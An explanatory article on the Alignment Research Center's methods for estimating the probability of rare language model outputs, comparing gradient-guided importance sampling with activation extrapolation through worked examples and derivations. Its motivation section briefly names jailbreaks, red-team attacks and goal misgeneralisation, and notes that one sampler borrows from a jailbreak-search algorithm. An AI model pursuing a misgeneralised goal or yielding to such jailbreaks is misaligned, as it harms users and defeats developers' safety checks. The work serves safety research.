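# Importance sampling versus activation extrapolation for estimating rare language model outputs

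## Estimating a probability too small to sample

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model's output has a given property when that property is too rare for random sampling to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem for language models and tested four methods on networks far smaller than any commercial system. In its announcement post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from behaving harmfully, described the work as its first empirical paper. Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the rare output, and they did better than the two that don't.

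### The formal problem

Write D for a distribution over inputs, M for the model, and C for a yes-or-no test of the model's output. The quantity to estimate is the probability that the test comes out "yes" when the input x comes from D:

Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

Both D and C need exact definitions, so that a program could in principle sample from D and compute C. An event that sounds vague can still meet this requirement. For Wu and Hilton's example, "the model writes buggy code", one can give the model's output to GPT-4, ask whether the code contains bugs, and set C to 1 whenever the reply ends in YES.

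The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* set out the theory behind the experiments a month before they came out. In it, C is a "catastrophe detector", a program that flags any proposed action that would cause large-scale harm. ARC admits in an appendix that nobody knows how to build a reliable one. But once C is fixed, the probability is a definite number, and so is the error in any estimate of it. ARC counted this as a large part of the problem's appeal. An earlier ARC problem, eliciting latent knowledge (roughly, getting at what a model knows even when its outputs don't reveal it), had no such measure of error because its target was an informal concept.

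In this formula, only the input is random. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random too, so one could also fix a single prompt and ask how often the reply is bad. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem this way. The two versions are closer than they look, because the model's random bits can be treated as part of the input, as Hilton pointed out when answering a question in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

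### The special case: one token comes out on top

Wu and Hilton narrowed the problem to one they could check. They asked how often a model's top choice for the next word is a particular word, such as "tree", when the input is a string of random words.

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models in the 2024 experiments had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in current chatbots, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and then transforms the vector at each position. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input. The most important activation here is the last one, computed just before the model scores the candidates for the next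 token. It has 512 entries in the models used in these experiments.

Multiplying that vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Ordinarily a program converts them into probabilities and draws the next token at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. At temperature 0 there is no draw: the token with the highest logit wins. So if t is the target token and M_t(x) is its logit on input x, the probability in question is

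Pr[ M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i ], with x drawn from D.

The input distribution D is also simple. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. One of their distributions draws tokens according to their frequency in English text, and a sample from it begins "ating. is invent School not found from", which nobody would type. They chose both the distribution and the event for convenience, and they concede that anyone who feared one particular token could block it with a filter. The toy version makes it possible to check estimates against a right answer, because the models are small enough that the researchers could run billions of samples once to find the true probabilities.

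The event "tree wins" is simple to describe as a set of final activations. The logit of "tree" must exceed the logit of each of the 48,261 rival tokens, and each of these inequalities is linear in the activation's 512 numbers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) defines the event directly as a constraint of this sort on activations. The same event has no simple description as a set of input strings, and in general one has to run the model on a string to find out whether it belongs. We therefore know exactly which region the activation has to land in, but still have to estimate how often random inputs put it there.

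The remaining term is the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each number it depends on changes. The gradient of the target logit with respect to the input text has an entry for every possible token at every position. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these entries, about 1.25 million for a 26-token input from the English distribution. Comparing the entries at one position gives only a rough idea of which replacement token would raise the target logit most, because the comparison treats the network as linear.

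### Why counting fails

The obvious approach is naive sampling, which means drawing inputs from D, running the model on each, and counting how many produce the rare output. It is unbiased and requires no knowledge of how the model works. With n samples and a true probability p, the expected number of hits is n × p.

Wu and Hilton gave each method a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs and chose target tokens whose true probabilities lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The table gives the arithmetic for that budget, with two smaller probabilities added at the bottom.

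| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Chance of no hits at all | Samples needed to expect ten hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 94% | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00007 | 99.993% | 10 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000007 | 99.9993% | 100 billion |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000000000000007 | 100%, near enough | 10²¹ |

Ten hits give an estimate with a typical error of around 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues' figure of about a million samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ also corresponds to about ten hits. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take ten times as many samples.

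Naive sampling's failure is fairly mild at the common end of the range, where a token with probability 10⁻⁵ appears at least once in nearly half of all runs. Wu and Hilton's remark that naive sampling would "almost never" return a positive estimate is therefore slightly too strong there, though it is right for rarer tokens. Even a positive estimate is of little use, because the smallest one that 65,536 samples can produce is 1 in 65,536. That is larger than every probability in the test, and about 15,000 times too high if the true probability is 1 in a billion.

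If an output never appears in n samples, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts its probability very likely below 3/n, which is about 1 in 22,000 here. No statistical analysis of the zero count can distinguish between probabilities far below that bound. For example, events with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ would both almost always produce zero hits, and their chances of doing so differ by less than one part in 100,000.

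More computing power lets sampling detect rarer outputs, but there is still a limit. In his talk, Hilton gives the example of a billion runs, where sampling can't detect anything rarer than about one in a billion. Detecting outputs ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs.

### Why such small numbers matter

An event that never occurs in 65,536 trials, or in a billion, can still matter, partly because language models are used so heavily. Liu and colleagues cite a reported figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT. At that rate, a behaviour with probability one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one at the bottom of Wu and Hilton's range would still occur two or three times a day. A behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁰ would occur about once every four days, and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ about once in 110 million years. Once every four days is tolerable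 for most faults, but not for a fault that must never happen, which is the case ARC has in mind.

Those calculations assume that the messages people send resemble the distribution used for the estimate. Often they won't, and ARC considers this the more serious concern. Inputs that are extremely rare in training can become common in deployment. People can cause this deliberately, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It can also happen without an adversary. A system may have learned a goal that matched the intended one on its training inputs but differs from it on others, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

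A member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability under today's distribution should be any guide to tomorrow's, if the worry is that the distribution will shift. Hilton gave a partial answer. In adversarial training, the usual remedy, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the model on them, so they too must first think of plausible situations. An estimator lets them be less precise about those situations. A tester who can't write one document convincing enough to trigger the behaviour might still write a template, randomise the details that are hard to get right, and use the estimator to assess whether any of the resulting documents would trigger it, even if only a tiny fraction would.

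ARC applies the same approach to a red team, whose job is to attack a model before release. It treats the team as a random process D that generates inputs, and estimates the probability that the team would ever succeed, even if it never has. This seems to provide an estimate of risk rather than a guarantee. ARC acknowledges that if the red team doesn't know about a dangerous input and couldn't construct it, the team cannot determine whether the model would misbehave on it.

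### What ARC hoped to gain

Ordinary training lowers a model's average error, and an event too rare to appear in the training data contributes nothing to that average. Adversarial training does address rare events, but only those that somebody finds. Wu and Hilton add that protection against one method of searching for bad inputs generally transfers poorly to other methods. ARC wanted to estimate the probability of a bad output without having to find an input that causes it. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate, reducing the risk from failures no one had seen.

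The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the probability of an output too rare to sample by examining how the network produces it. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 restatement of the programme, gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸, and naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single instance. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each one separately, with about three million runs in all.

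The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The saving therefore comes from a claim about the network's structure. ARC stipulates that we understand the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent. In a real network, somebody would have to establish this, or assume it and accept the error.

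### Two families of methods

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights each occurrence to estimate the output's probability under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton's two versions, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), use gradients to determine which inputs to favour.

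Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and computes the probability under that distribution that the target token has the highest logit. It doesn't need an input that triggers the output. The stronger of Wu and Hilton's two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), relies on a presumption of independence similar to the one in ARC's example.

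ARC's reasoning favors activation extrapolation, which at least tries to model something inside the network, but importance sampling outperformed it in 2024. Hilton called the split between white-box methods, which use a model's internals, and black-box methods, which don't, "a little bit arbitrary", because his supposedly black-box importance samplers compute gradients through the whole network, while QLD reads only the last activation. It is therefore unclear whether the result shows that one can estimate rare outputs well with a good search for triggering inputs and little knowledge of the network's structure.

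## Importance sampling guided by gradients

The reweighting in importance sampling works with almost any sampling distribution, but a poor one can require at least as many samples as plain counting. Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose the distribution. Their two samplers differ mainly in whether they treat the tokens of an input separately or together.

### The reweighting identity

Write p(x) for the probability of input x under the input distribution D. Call x a hit if the target token gets the highest logit on it, and let H(x) be 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The probability P of the rare output is the total probability of all the hits:

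P = Σ p(x) · H(x).

Now take any other distribution q that gives every hit some chance of appearing. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · H(x).

The second sum is an average over inputs drawn from q. To estimate it, one draws n inputs from q, runs the model on each, adds up p(x)/q(x) over the hits, and divides by n. The ratio p(x)/q(x), called the importance weight, is below 1 for inputs that are more likely under q than under p and above 1 for inputs that are less likely.

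Suppose every input is six tokens long, each token is equally likely to be any of ten, and the model outputs the target only when all six tokens are "A". The true probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so 1,000 ordinary samples will almost certainly contain no hit. Let q instead draw "A" with probability 0.9 at each position and split the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine tokens. A sample from q is a hit with probability 0.9⁶, about 53 per cent, so 1,000 samples contain about 531 hits. Each hit has weight 0.000001/0.531441, or about 0.00000188. Adding up 531 of these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.000001, which matches the true probability, with a typical error of 3 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion samples to be as accurate.

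The best possible q would draw only hits, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal P, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But this q assigns each hit x the probability p(x)/P, so computing it requires already knowing P. In practice, we need a q that makes hits more likely than they are under p and whose probabilities we can still compute.

### Tilting by a score

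Both of Wu and Hilton's samplers use a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from statistical physics. Give every input a score s(x) that is higher for inputs more likely to be hits, and set

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z,

where T is a positive number called the temperature and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Inputs with high scores gain probability at the expense of the rest, and an input that D could never produce stays impossible. As Wu (2025) notes in his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, this temperature has nothing to do with the one that controls how a model picks its next token, which stays at 0 throughout.

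The distribution in the six-token example is a tilt of this kind. Each "A" has a score of 4.39 (the natural logarithm of 81), every other token has a score of 0, and the total score is the sum over the six positions. At T = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of "A" at each position by 81, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Other temperatures give the following results.

| Temperature | Chance of "A" at each position | Expected hits in 65,536 samples | Expected strings with no "A" at all |
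|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 65,000 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 34,829 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 25% | 16 | 11,664 |
| no tilt | 10% | 0.07 | 34,829 |

Lowering T produces more hits here because the score exactly captures what causes them. In practice, the score is only an estimate. If some hits have low scores, a low temperature makes them even rarer than under D and gives them enormous weights when they are sampled. A high temperature avoids this but keeps the sampling distribution close to D, so hits stay rare.

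Wu and Hilton give a precise form of this trade-off in a footnote. Among all distributions q, the Boltzmann tilt is the one that maximises

(average score under q) − T · KL(q‖p).

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. T therefore sets how strongly the expression penalizes moving away from the original distribution. Substituting the formula for the tilted distribution, q*, shows that the expression above equals T·ln Z − T·KL(q‖q*) for every q. The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q*, so q* maximizes the expression.

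This argument doesn't determine which T gives the best estimates, so Wu and Hilton tuned it separately for each sampler, model and input distribution. They tried nine values between 0.2 and 5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and kept the one with the lowest error on 100 tokens with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. These tokens were more common than the test tokens, so T was not tuned on the test tokens. They think more careful tuning, with more and rarer tokens, would probably have improved both samplers moderately.

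### ITGIS: scoring tokens one position at a time

ITGIS keeps the tokens independent, as they are under D, but changes the probabilities at each position. To do this, it uses gradients to score every token at every position.

Tokens are discrete, so ITGIS represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The network can also run on values between 0 and 1, so the target logit can be differentiated with respect to each entry. At position i, the derivative for "dog" minus the derivative for the current token estimates how much the target logit would change if "dog" replaced that token. The subtracted derivative is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the scores are turned into probabilities, and ITGIS can use the raw derivatives as scores.

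One gradient describes the neighbourhood of one input. ITGIS wants to know how a token affects the target logit on average, so it defines the score of token v at position i as

s_i(v) = the average, over inputs x′ drawn from q, of the gradient entry for v at position i,

and tilts each position separately:

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

The definition is circular. The scores are averages over q, and q depends on the scores. Averaging over the original distribution would avoid the circle, but it would describe how tokens act in ordinary inputs, where the target logit is nowhere near the top. ITGIS instead solves the two equations by repeated approximation:

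1. Set every score to 0, so that q starts out equal to D.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current q and run the model on them.
3. Compute an importance sampling estimate from the batch. The weight of a hit is the product, over positions, of p_i divided by the current q_i.
4. Compute the gradient of the target logit on each input and average the gradients over the batch.
5. Update the scores to a weighted average of all the batch gradients so far. The newest has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on, before dividing by the total weight.
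6. Compute the new q from the new scores and go back to step 2.

The loop runs 256 times and uses 65,536 inputs. With the factor of 0.9, a gradient from seven batches ago counts about half as much as the latest one. This averaging smooths out the noise of single batches while still letting the scores adjust as q changes. ITGIS returns the unweighted average of the 256 batch estimates.

Changing q during the run does not bias the estimate. The q for each batch depends only on earlier batches and is fixed before the batch begins. Whatever happened earlier, the expected value of the next batch estimate is P, so the expected value of the average is P too. However, the first batch is naive sampling, and it and the batches soon after it usually contain no hits. If the first 20 batches contain no hits and the rest are accurate, the final estimate is about 8 per cent too low. The slight chance of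 an early hit balances this on average. A hit in the first batch has weight 1 and would by itself add 1/65,536 to the final estimate, which is about fifteen times the true probability of a one-in-a-million event.

The score also depends only on the target's logit. A token that raises the logit of "tree" may raise the logit of "trees" even more, and then "tree" still doesn't have the highest logit. This can waste samples, but it can't bias the estimate, because ITGIS checks whether the target has the highest logit for each input.

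The more serious weakness is that ITGIS adds up the separate effects of individual tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose a match raises the logit by c, nothing else affects it, and each of the two positions is equally likely to hold any of ten tokens. Choosing "A" for the last position raises the logit only when the token before it is also "A", so the average gradient for "A" at the last position is c times the probability of "A" at the position before. At the start that probability is one tenth for every token, so all ten tokens get the same score and the tilt leaves q unchanged.

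Random variation between batches can break this tie, and the result may be worse. If "A" becomes slightly more common at one position, its score rises at the other. That raises its probability there, which in turn raises its score at the first position. When c is more than ten times T, this loop amplifies the small lead until nearly every sample ends in "A A", which is only one of the ten kinds of match. No distribution with independent tokens can do much better, since it can't make the tokens match without also fixing which token they will be.

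### MHIS: a random walk through whole inputs

MHIS scores the whole input at once, and the score is simply the target logit:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z.

This distribution can favour matching tokens without preferring any particular pair. It is hard to sample from because Z is a sum over every possible input, far too many to run through the model, and q no longer splits into one distribution per position. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a standard solution. It takes a random walk from input to input that, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to its probability under q. The rules for the walk use only ratios of these probabilities, so Z cancels.

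The walk starts at an input drawn from D. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Compute the gradient g of the target logit at that position, with the rest of the input held as it is.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(g_v/T), and call the changed input x′.
4. Run the model on x′ and compute the acceptance ratio r.
5. Move to x′ with probability r, or for certain if r is 1 or more. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

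Writing φ(x′|x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x, the acceptance ratio is

r = [p_i(x′_i)/p_i(x_i)] · exp((M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T) · [φ(x|x′)/φ(x′|x)].

The first two factors compare q at the two inputs. The third corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other, and it also requires a gradient at x′. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to find jailbreak prompts.

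Steps 3 and 4 make a quick guess and then check it exactly. If the target logit depended linearly on the token at position i, the three factors would multiply to 1 and the walk would accept every proposal. Rejections happen only because the gradient misestimated the effect of a replacement. A poor gradient therefore slows the walk but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. ITGIS has no such check on its proposals, though its weights are still correct.

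MHIS handles the matching-token example much better than ITGIS. The gradient at the last position favours whichever token, "A" or "B", is in the second-to-last position. MHIS uses the gradient for the actual input, whereas ITGIS averages gradients across inputs and loses this dependence on the second-to-last token.

The early part of the walk still reflects its starting point, an ordinary input where the target logit is usually low, so MHIS discards an initial burn-in period. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, each with 1,024 burn-in steps and 2,048 recorded steps, for a total of 65,536 recorded inputs. The burn-in raises the total compute to about one and a half times the nominal budget. Neighbouring inputs in a walk differ by at most one token, so these samples contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

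For the weights, dividing p(x) by q(x) gives

p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T).

The last line of the published pseudocode has exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z instead, which is the reciprocal of the correct ratio, and the pseudocode in Wu's thesis repeats it. In the six-token example at T = 1, this would give the event a probability of about 282,000. It is presumably a misprint, since the text of both works correctly defines the weight as p(x)/q(x).

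This formula no longer contains the original probability p(x). Parulekar and Liu object that importance sampling requires the exact probability of each input sequence under the original distribution. That is true of ITGIS, but MHIS needs only the ratio of the probabilities of two inputs that differ in one token and, in practice, a convenient way to draw replacement tokens. All of these are easy to obtain when the tokens are independent.

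Z itself is unknown, and MHIS estimates it from the inputs it has already recorded. Averaging exp(−M_t(x)/T) over q cancels the tilt and leaves 1/Z, so the reciprocal of the sample average estimates Z. Substituting this into the weights turns the whole estimate into a fraction:

(sum of exp(−M_t/T) over the recorded hits) ÷ (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all recorded inputs).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and it would equal 1 if every recorded input were a hit, however rare hits are under D. MHIS must therefore sample ordinary inputs as well as hits. In the six-token example, suppose each "A" raises the target logit by 4.39. Strings with no "A" make up 53 per cent of D, but at T = 1 a run of 65,536 samples usually contains none. The denominator then loses about half its value, so the estimate is about double what it should be. At T = 2 a run contains about a thousand hits and a thousand strings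 with no "A", and the problem disappears. ITGIS can compute its q exactly, so it doesn't have this problem and can use the lower temperature.

Wu and Hilton say that the method of estimating Z matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps. That may well be true at the temperatures they used, since they chose them to minimise error. For the English distribution, the best temperatures for MHIS were 1.5, 2.24 and 1.5 in the one-, two- and four-layer models, while ITGIS did best at 0.45, 0.67 and 0.45. One would expect this pattern if MHIS has to keep sampling ordinary inputs. But the order reverses for strings of hexadecimal characters, where MHIS did best at 0.67 in all three models and ITGIS at 1, 1.5 and 5. The two methods also use different scores, so their temperatures aren't strictly comparable.

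### Why the estimates usually come out too low

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many runs, but a tester normally has one run, and its estimate can be far from that average.

Suppose the six-token model now outputs the target in two cases, when all six tokens are "A" and when all six are "B", so the true probability is two in a million. The sampler has found only the first case and uses the same q as before, with "A" at 0.9 and each other token, including "B", at 1/90. A sample from q is all "B"s about once in 530 billion draws, so a run of 65,536 samples has about a 1 in 8 million chance of including one. Almost every run therefore returns an estimate close to one in a million, half the true value.

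The estimator is still unbiased. If an all-"B" string turned up, its weight would be 531,441, and the estimated probability would jump to about 8. Because the chance of this is 1 in 8 million, it adds one in a million to the long-run average, which is the missing half. But a single run will almost certainly miss the string and give an estimate of about half the true probability. The usual checks don't reveal the problem, because the tens of thousands of hits have similar weights and the calculated error is below half a per cent.

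ITGIS can end up in this position through the feedback described above, if "A" helps more when there are other "A"s around it. MHIS can get stuck because it has to change six tokens one at a time to get from all "A"s to all "B"s, and the mixed strings in between may have such low target logits that the walk almost never crosses them. Running 32 walks from different starting points helps, since some may reach the second cause. But if the walks can't cross, the number that end up at each cause depends on where they started and may not match the proportions under q.

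The errors are lopsided because ITGIS estimates are never negative and average to P. At most one run in ten can therefore give an estimate ten times too high, and at most one in a thousand can give an estimate a thousand times too high, but no similar limit applies to estimates that are too low. The limit on overestimates doesn't apply to MHIS, because MHIS also estimates Z, as its overestimate in the six-token example shows. Even so, a cause that its walks never reach adds nothing to the numerator of its estimate.

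Longer inputs make the imbalance worse because the ITGIS weight is a product with one factor per position. QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process*, a lecture on computational economics, describes the same behaviour in a running product of probability ratios. The product's mean stays at 1 at every length, but the product itself converges to zero with probability 1, and the mean is hard to confirm by ordinary simulation. In the toy distribution, each "A" multiplies the weight by 1/9 and each other token multiplies it by 9. The average weight over all samples, including misses, is 1 for strings of any length. But for a string of 26 tokens a typical weight is around 10⁻²⁰, and the average depends on strings too rare to appear in any feasible run. A tilt this strong at every position is therefore safe only if the strings it rarely samples contain few hits.

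If a run has no hits, every term in the sum is 0, and so is the estimate. A zero estimate is always wrong for an event that can happen, and the scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used to compare methods gives it an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu report that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets.

Both samplers are most likely to return an estimate of zero when the gradient contains no information about where the hits are. If the target logit stayed flat until all six tokens were "A", the gradient at every other string would be zero, and both samplers would simply draw from D, where a hit is a one-in-a-million event. The Alignment Research Center concedes that more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS, which are simple by comparison. A better sampler would find more hits when the scores contain some information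 about where they are, but its estimate would still be zero unless it drew at least one triggering input.

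## Extrapolating from a fitted distribution of activations

Activation extrapolation does not need an input that triggers the rare output, because it measures how close ordinary inputs come to producing it. Suppose the model outputs neither "tree" nor "river" in 65,536 runs, but the logit for "tree" is typically 10 below the highest logit and the logit for "river" is typically 20 below, with the same spread around those averages. Naive sampling estimates both probabilities as zero, although the gaps suggest that "tree" is much more likely than "river".

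Wu and Hilton hoped this approach would work even when it is infeasible to find an input that triggers the output, as with a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function. Their two versions, GLD and QLD, need only samples from the input distribution. The Alignment Research Center notes that both would therefore run unchanged on text whose tokens depend on one another, whereas ITGIS works only with independent tokens.

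### GLD: a Gaussian fitted to the logit gap

For each input, GLD takes the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target has the highest logit when this difference is positive. GLD computes the difference's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 65,536 ordinary inputs. It then treats the difference as Gaussian with these parameters and calculates the probability that it exceeds zero.

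If the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero lies 5 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds zero with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about once in 3.5 million inputs. With 65,536 inputs, the sampling error in the standard deviation is about 0.3 per cent, which changes the estimate by only about 7 per cent. Wu and Hilton say that far fewer samples would have been enough.

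Assuming a Gaussian shape is a much bigger source of error. The largest of 65,536 Gaussian draws usually lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the sample contains almost no evidence about the shape of the distribution at 5 standard deviations. Suppose that on one input in a thousand the gap still averages −10 but has a standard deviation of 4. These inputs raise the overall standard deviation from 2 to only 2.003, so GLD's estimate hardly changes. But on these inputs zero is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the true overall probability of a win about 22 times the estimate. Most runs of 65,536 samples would still contain no win that could reveal the error.

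Wu and Hilton didn't use the Gaussian probability directly. GLD's output is

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

where a, b, c and ε are adjustable constants. The formula comes from a standard approximation. At z standard deviations above the mean, the tail of a Gaussian has probability close to exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Here z is |μ|/σ, so setting a to 1/√2 and ε to 0 reproduces the exponential. The denominator grows only from 10.7 to 15.0 as the tail probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, so a constant factor, e to the power b, can stand in for it. The last constant, c, stops the estimate from falling too close to zero.

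Wu and Hilton chose the four constants separately for each input distribution, to minimise the error on target tokens whose true probabilities they knew. If the real tail is consistently wider than a Gaussian one, a smaller value of a can correct for it. GLD as tested is therefore a calibration curve with a Gaussian shape, and its only inputs from the network are μ and σ for each token. Fitting the curve requires already knowing the probabilities of similar rare tokens. They meant GLD as a simple baseline for their main method, QLD.

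### QLD: splitting activations and recombining them

GLD reduces each input to one number, while QLD keeps the whole final activation, splits it into two parts, and treats those parts as if they could be swapped between inputs.

Suppose a sample contains four activations with two parts each: (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). The model produces the target output when the parts add up to more than 5, which happens in none of the four. If the parts are independent, the 3 in the first activation could just as well have occurred with the 3 in the second. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 16 combinations. Only one of them, (3, 3), adds up to more than 5, so the estimated probability of the target output is 1/16.

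A real activation has 512 entries, and QLD first has to make them comparable. One entry may vary far more than another, and two entries may rise and fall together. Whitening is a change of coordinates that removes both differences. For two entries x and y with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the whitened pair is x and (y − 0.8x)/0.6. Subtracting 0.8x takes out whatever x predicts about y, and dividing by 0.6 brings the standard deviation back to 1. For all 512 entries, QLD computes the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the sampled activations, finds a matrix A for which AAᵀ = Σ, and replaces each activation v with

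u = A⁻¹(v − m).

The whitened activations have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

QLD then needs a direction along which to split them. The acceptance region is the set of whitened activations that give the target the highest logit. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because it is defined by linear inequalities, one for each rival token. QLD uses the direction d from the average activation, now at the origin, to the nearest point of the region. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, points closer to the origin would have higher density, so this nearest point would be the most likely activation in the region. Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying others, including the one in which the target's logit rises fastest.

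To find this point approximately, they start from an arbitrary point, pick at random one of the inequalities it violates, and move to the nearest point that satisfies that inequality. They repeat this until the point satisfies every inequality, then shrink it towards the origin by 1 per cent and repeat the process. After 200 steps they stop shrinking and accept the next point that satisfies every inequality. They mention some minor bugs in the routine's numerical tolerance, found after the experiments, but didn't expect them to have affected the results. Parulekar and Liu later corrected a tolerance check in the public code that wrongly rejected points near the boundary, and they report that QLD did better after the correction than in the 2024 results.

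With d fixed, QLD splits each whitened activation u into

a = (u · d) d and b = u − a.

The first part, a, amounts to a single number, the distance along d. Whitening makes a uncorrelated with the remainder, b, across the sample. QLD combines every a with every b, and its estimate is the fraction of combinations that fall in the acceptance region.

With 65,536 activations there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and checking each against 48,261 inequalities would take about 200 trillion checks. Convexity makes this unnecessary. For a fixed remainder, every logit changes linearly with the amount of d added, so each inequality sets an upper or a lower limit on that amount. The target has the highest logit when the amount is between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If the highest lower limit is above the lowest upper limit, no amount of d works for that remainder.

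QLD therefore sorts the 65,536 first parts once, from smallest to largest. For each remainder, it searches the sorted list for the two ends of the winning interval. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding an end takes about 16 comparisons. The number of entries inside the interval is the number of accepted combinations for that remainder. For example, if the interval starts just above the 65,530th entry and extends past the last one, the remainder contributes six. QLD adds up these counts over all remainders and divides by 65,536².

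Most of QLD's compute goes to running the model on the 65,536 inputs. QLD can reuse the resulting activations for every target token, whereas ITGIS and MHIS need new samples for each target.

### How many samples recombination saves

The smallest positive estimate QLD can give is 1 in 4.3 billion, where 4.3 billion is the square of the budget. Wu and Hilton chose this budget because its square exceeds a billion, which is enough to cover their whole test range.

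The 4.3 billion combinations contain less information than the same number of independent samples, because each remainder appears in 65,536 of them. How much QLD gains depends on how evenly the two parts share responsibility for the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a simplified case in which a and b are both single numbers, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The target wins when

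αa + βb > t, with α and β at least 0 and α² + β² = 1.

They state how many samples QLD needs here without showing the derivation, but it is short:

1. The combination αa + βb is itself a Gaussian with variance 1, so the probability of a win is p ≈ exp(−t²/2), leaving out slowly changing factors.
2. By the same approximation, a value of a above L occurs about once in exp(L²/2) samples. Among n samples, the largest a is therefore about L, where n = exp(L²/2). The largest b is about L too.
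3. Recombination can put the largest a together with the largest b, which gives αL + βL. For this to reach t, L must be at least t/(α + β).
4. Substituting this L into n = exp(L²/2) gives n ≈ exp(t²/(2(α + β)²)), which equals p raised to the power −1/(α + β)².

Naive sampling can't perform the third step because it uses only the values of αa + βb that occurred. The largest of these is about L, so naive sampling needs L = t and about 1/p samples. The table gives the result for three ways of splitting the event, ignoring constant factors.

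| The target wins when | (α + β)² | Samples needed | For p = 10⁻⁵ | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > t (no split) | 1 | p⁻¹ | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| a + 2b > t√5 (1:2 split) | 9/5 | p^(−5/9) | 600 | 100,000 |
| a + b > t√2 (even split) | 2 | p^(−1/2) | 320 | 32,000 |

Without a split, b does not affect the outcome, so swapping remainders does not help. An even split gives the full quadratic gain that the method is named for.

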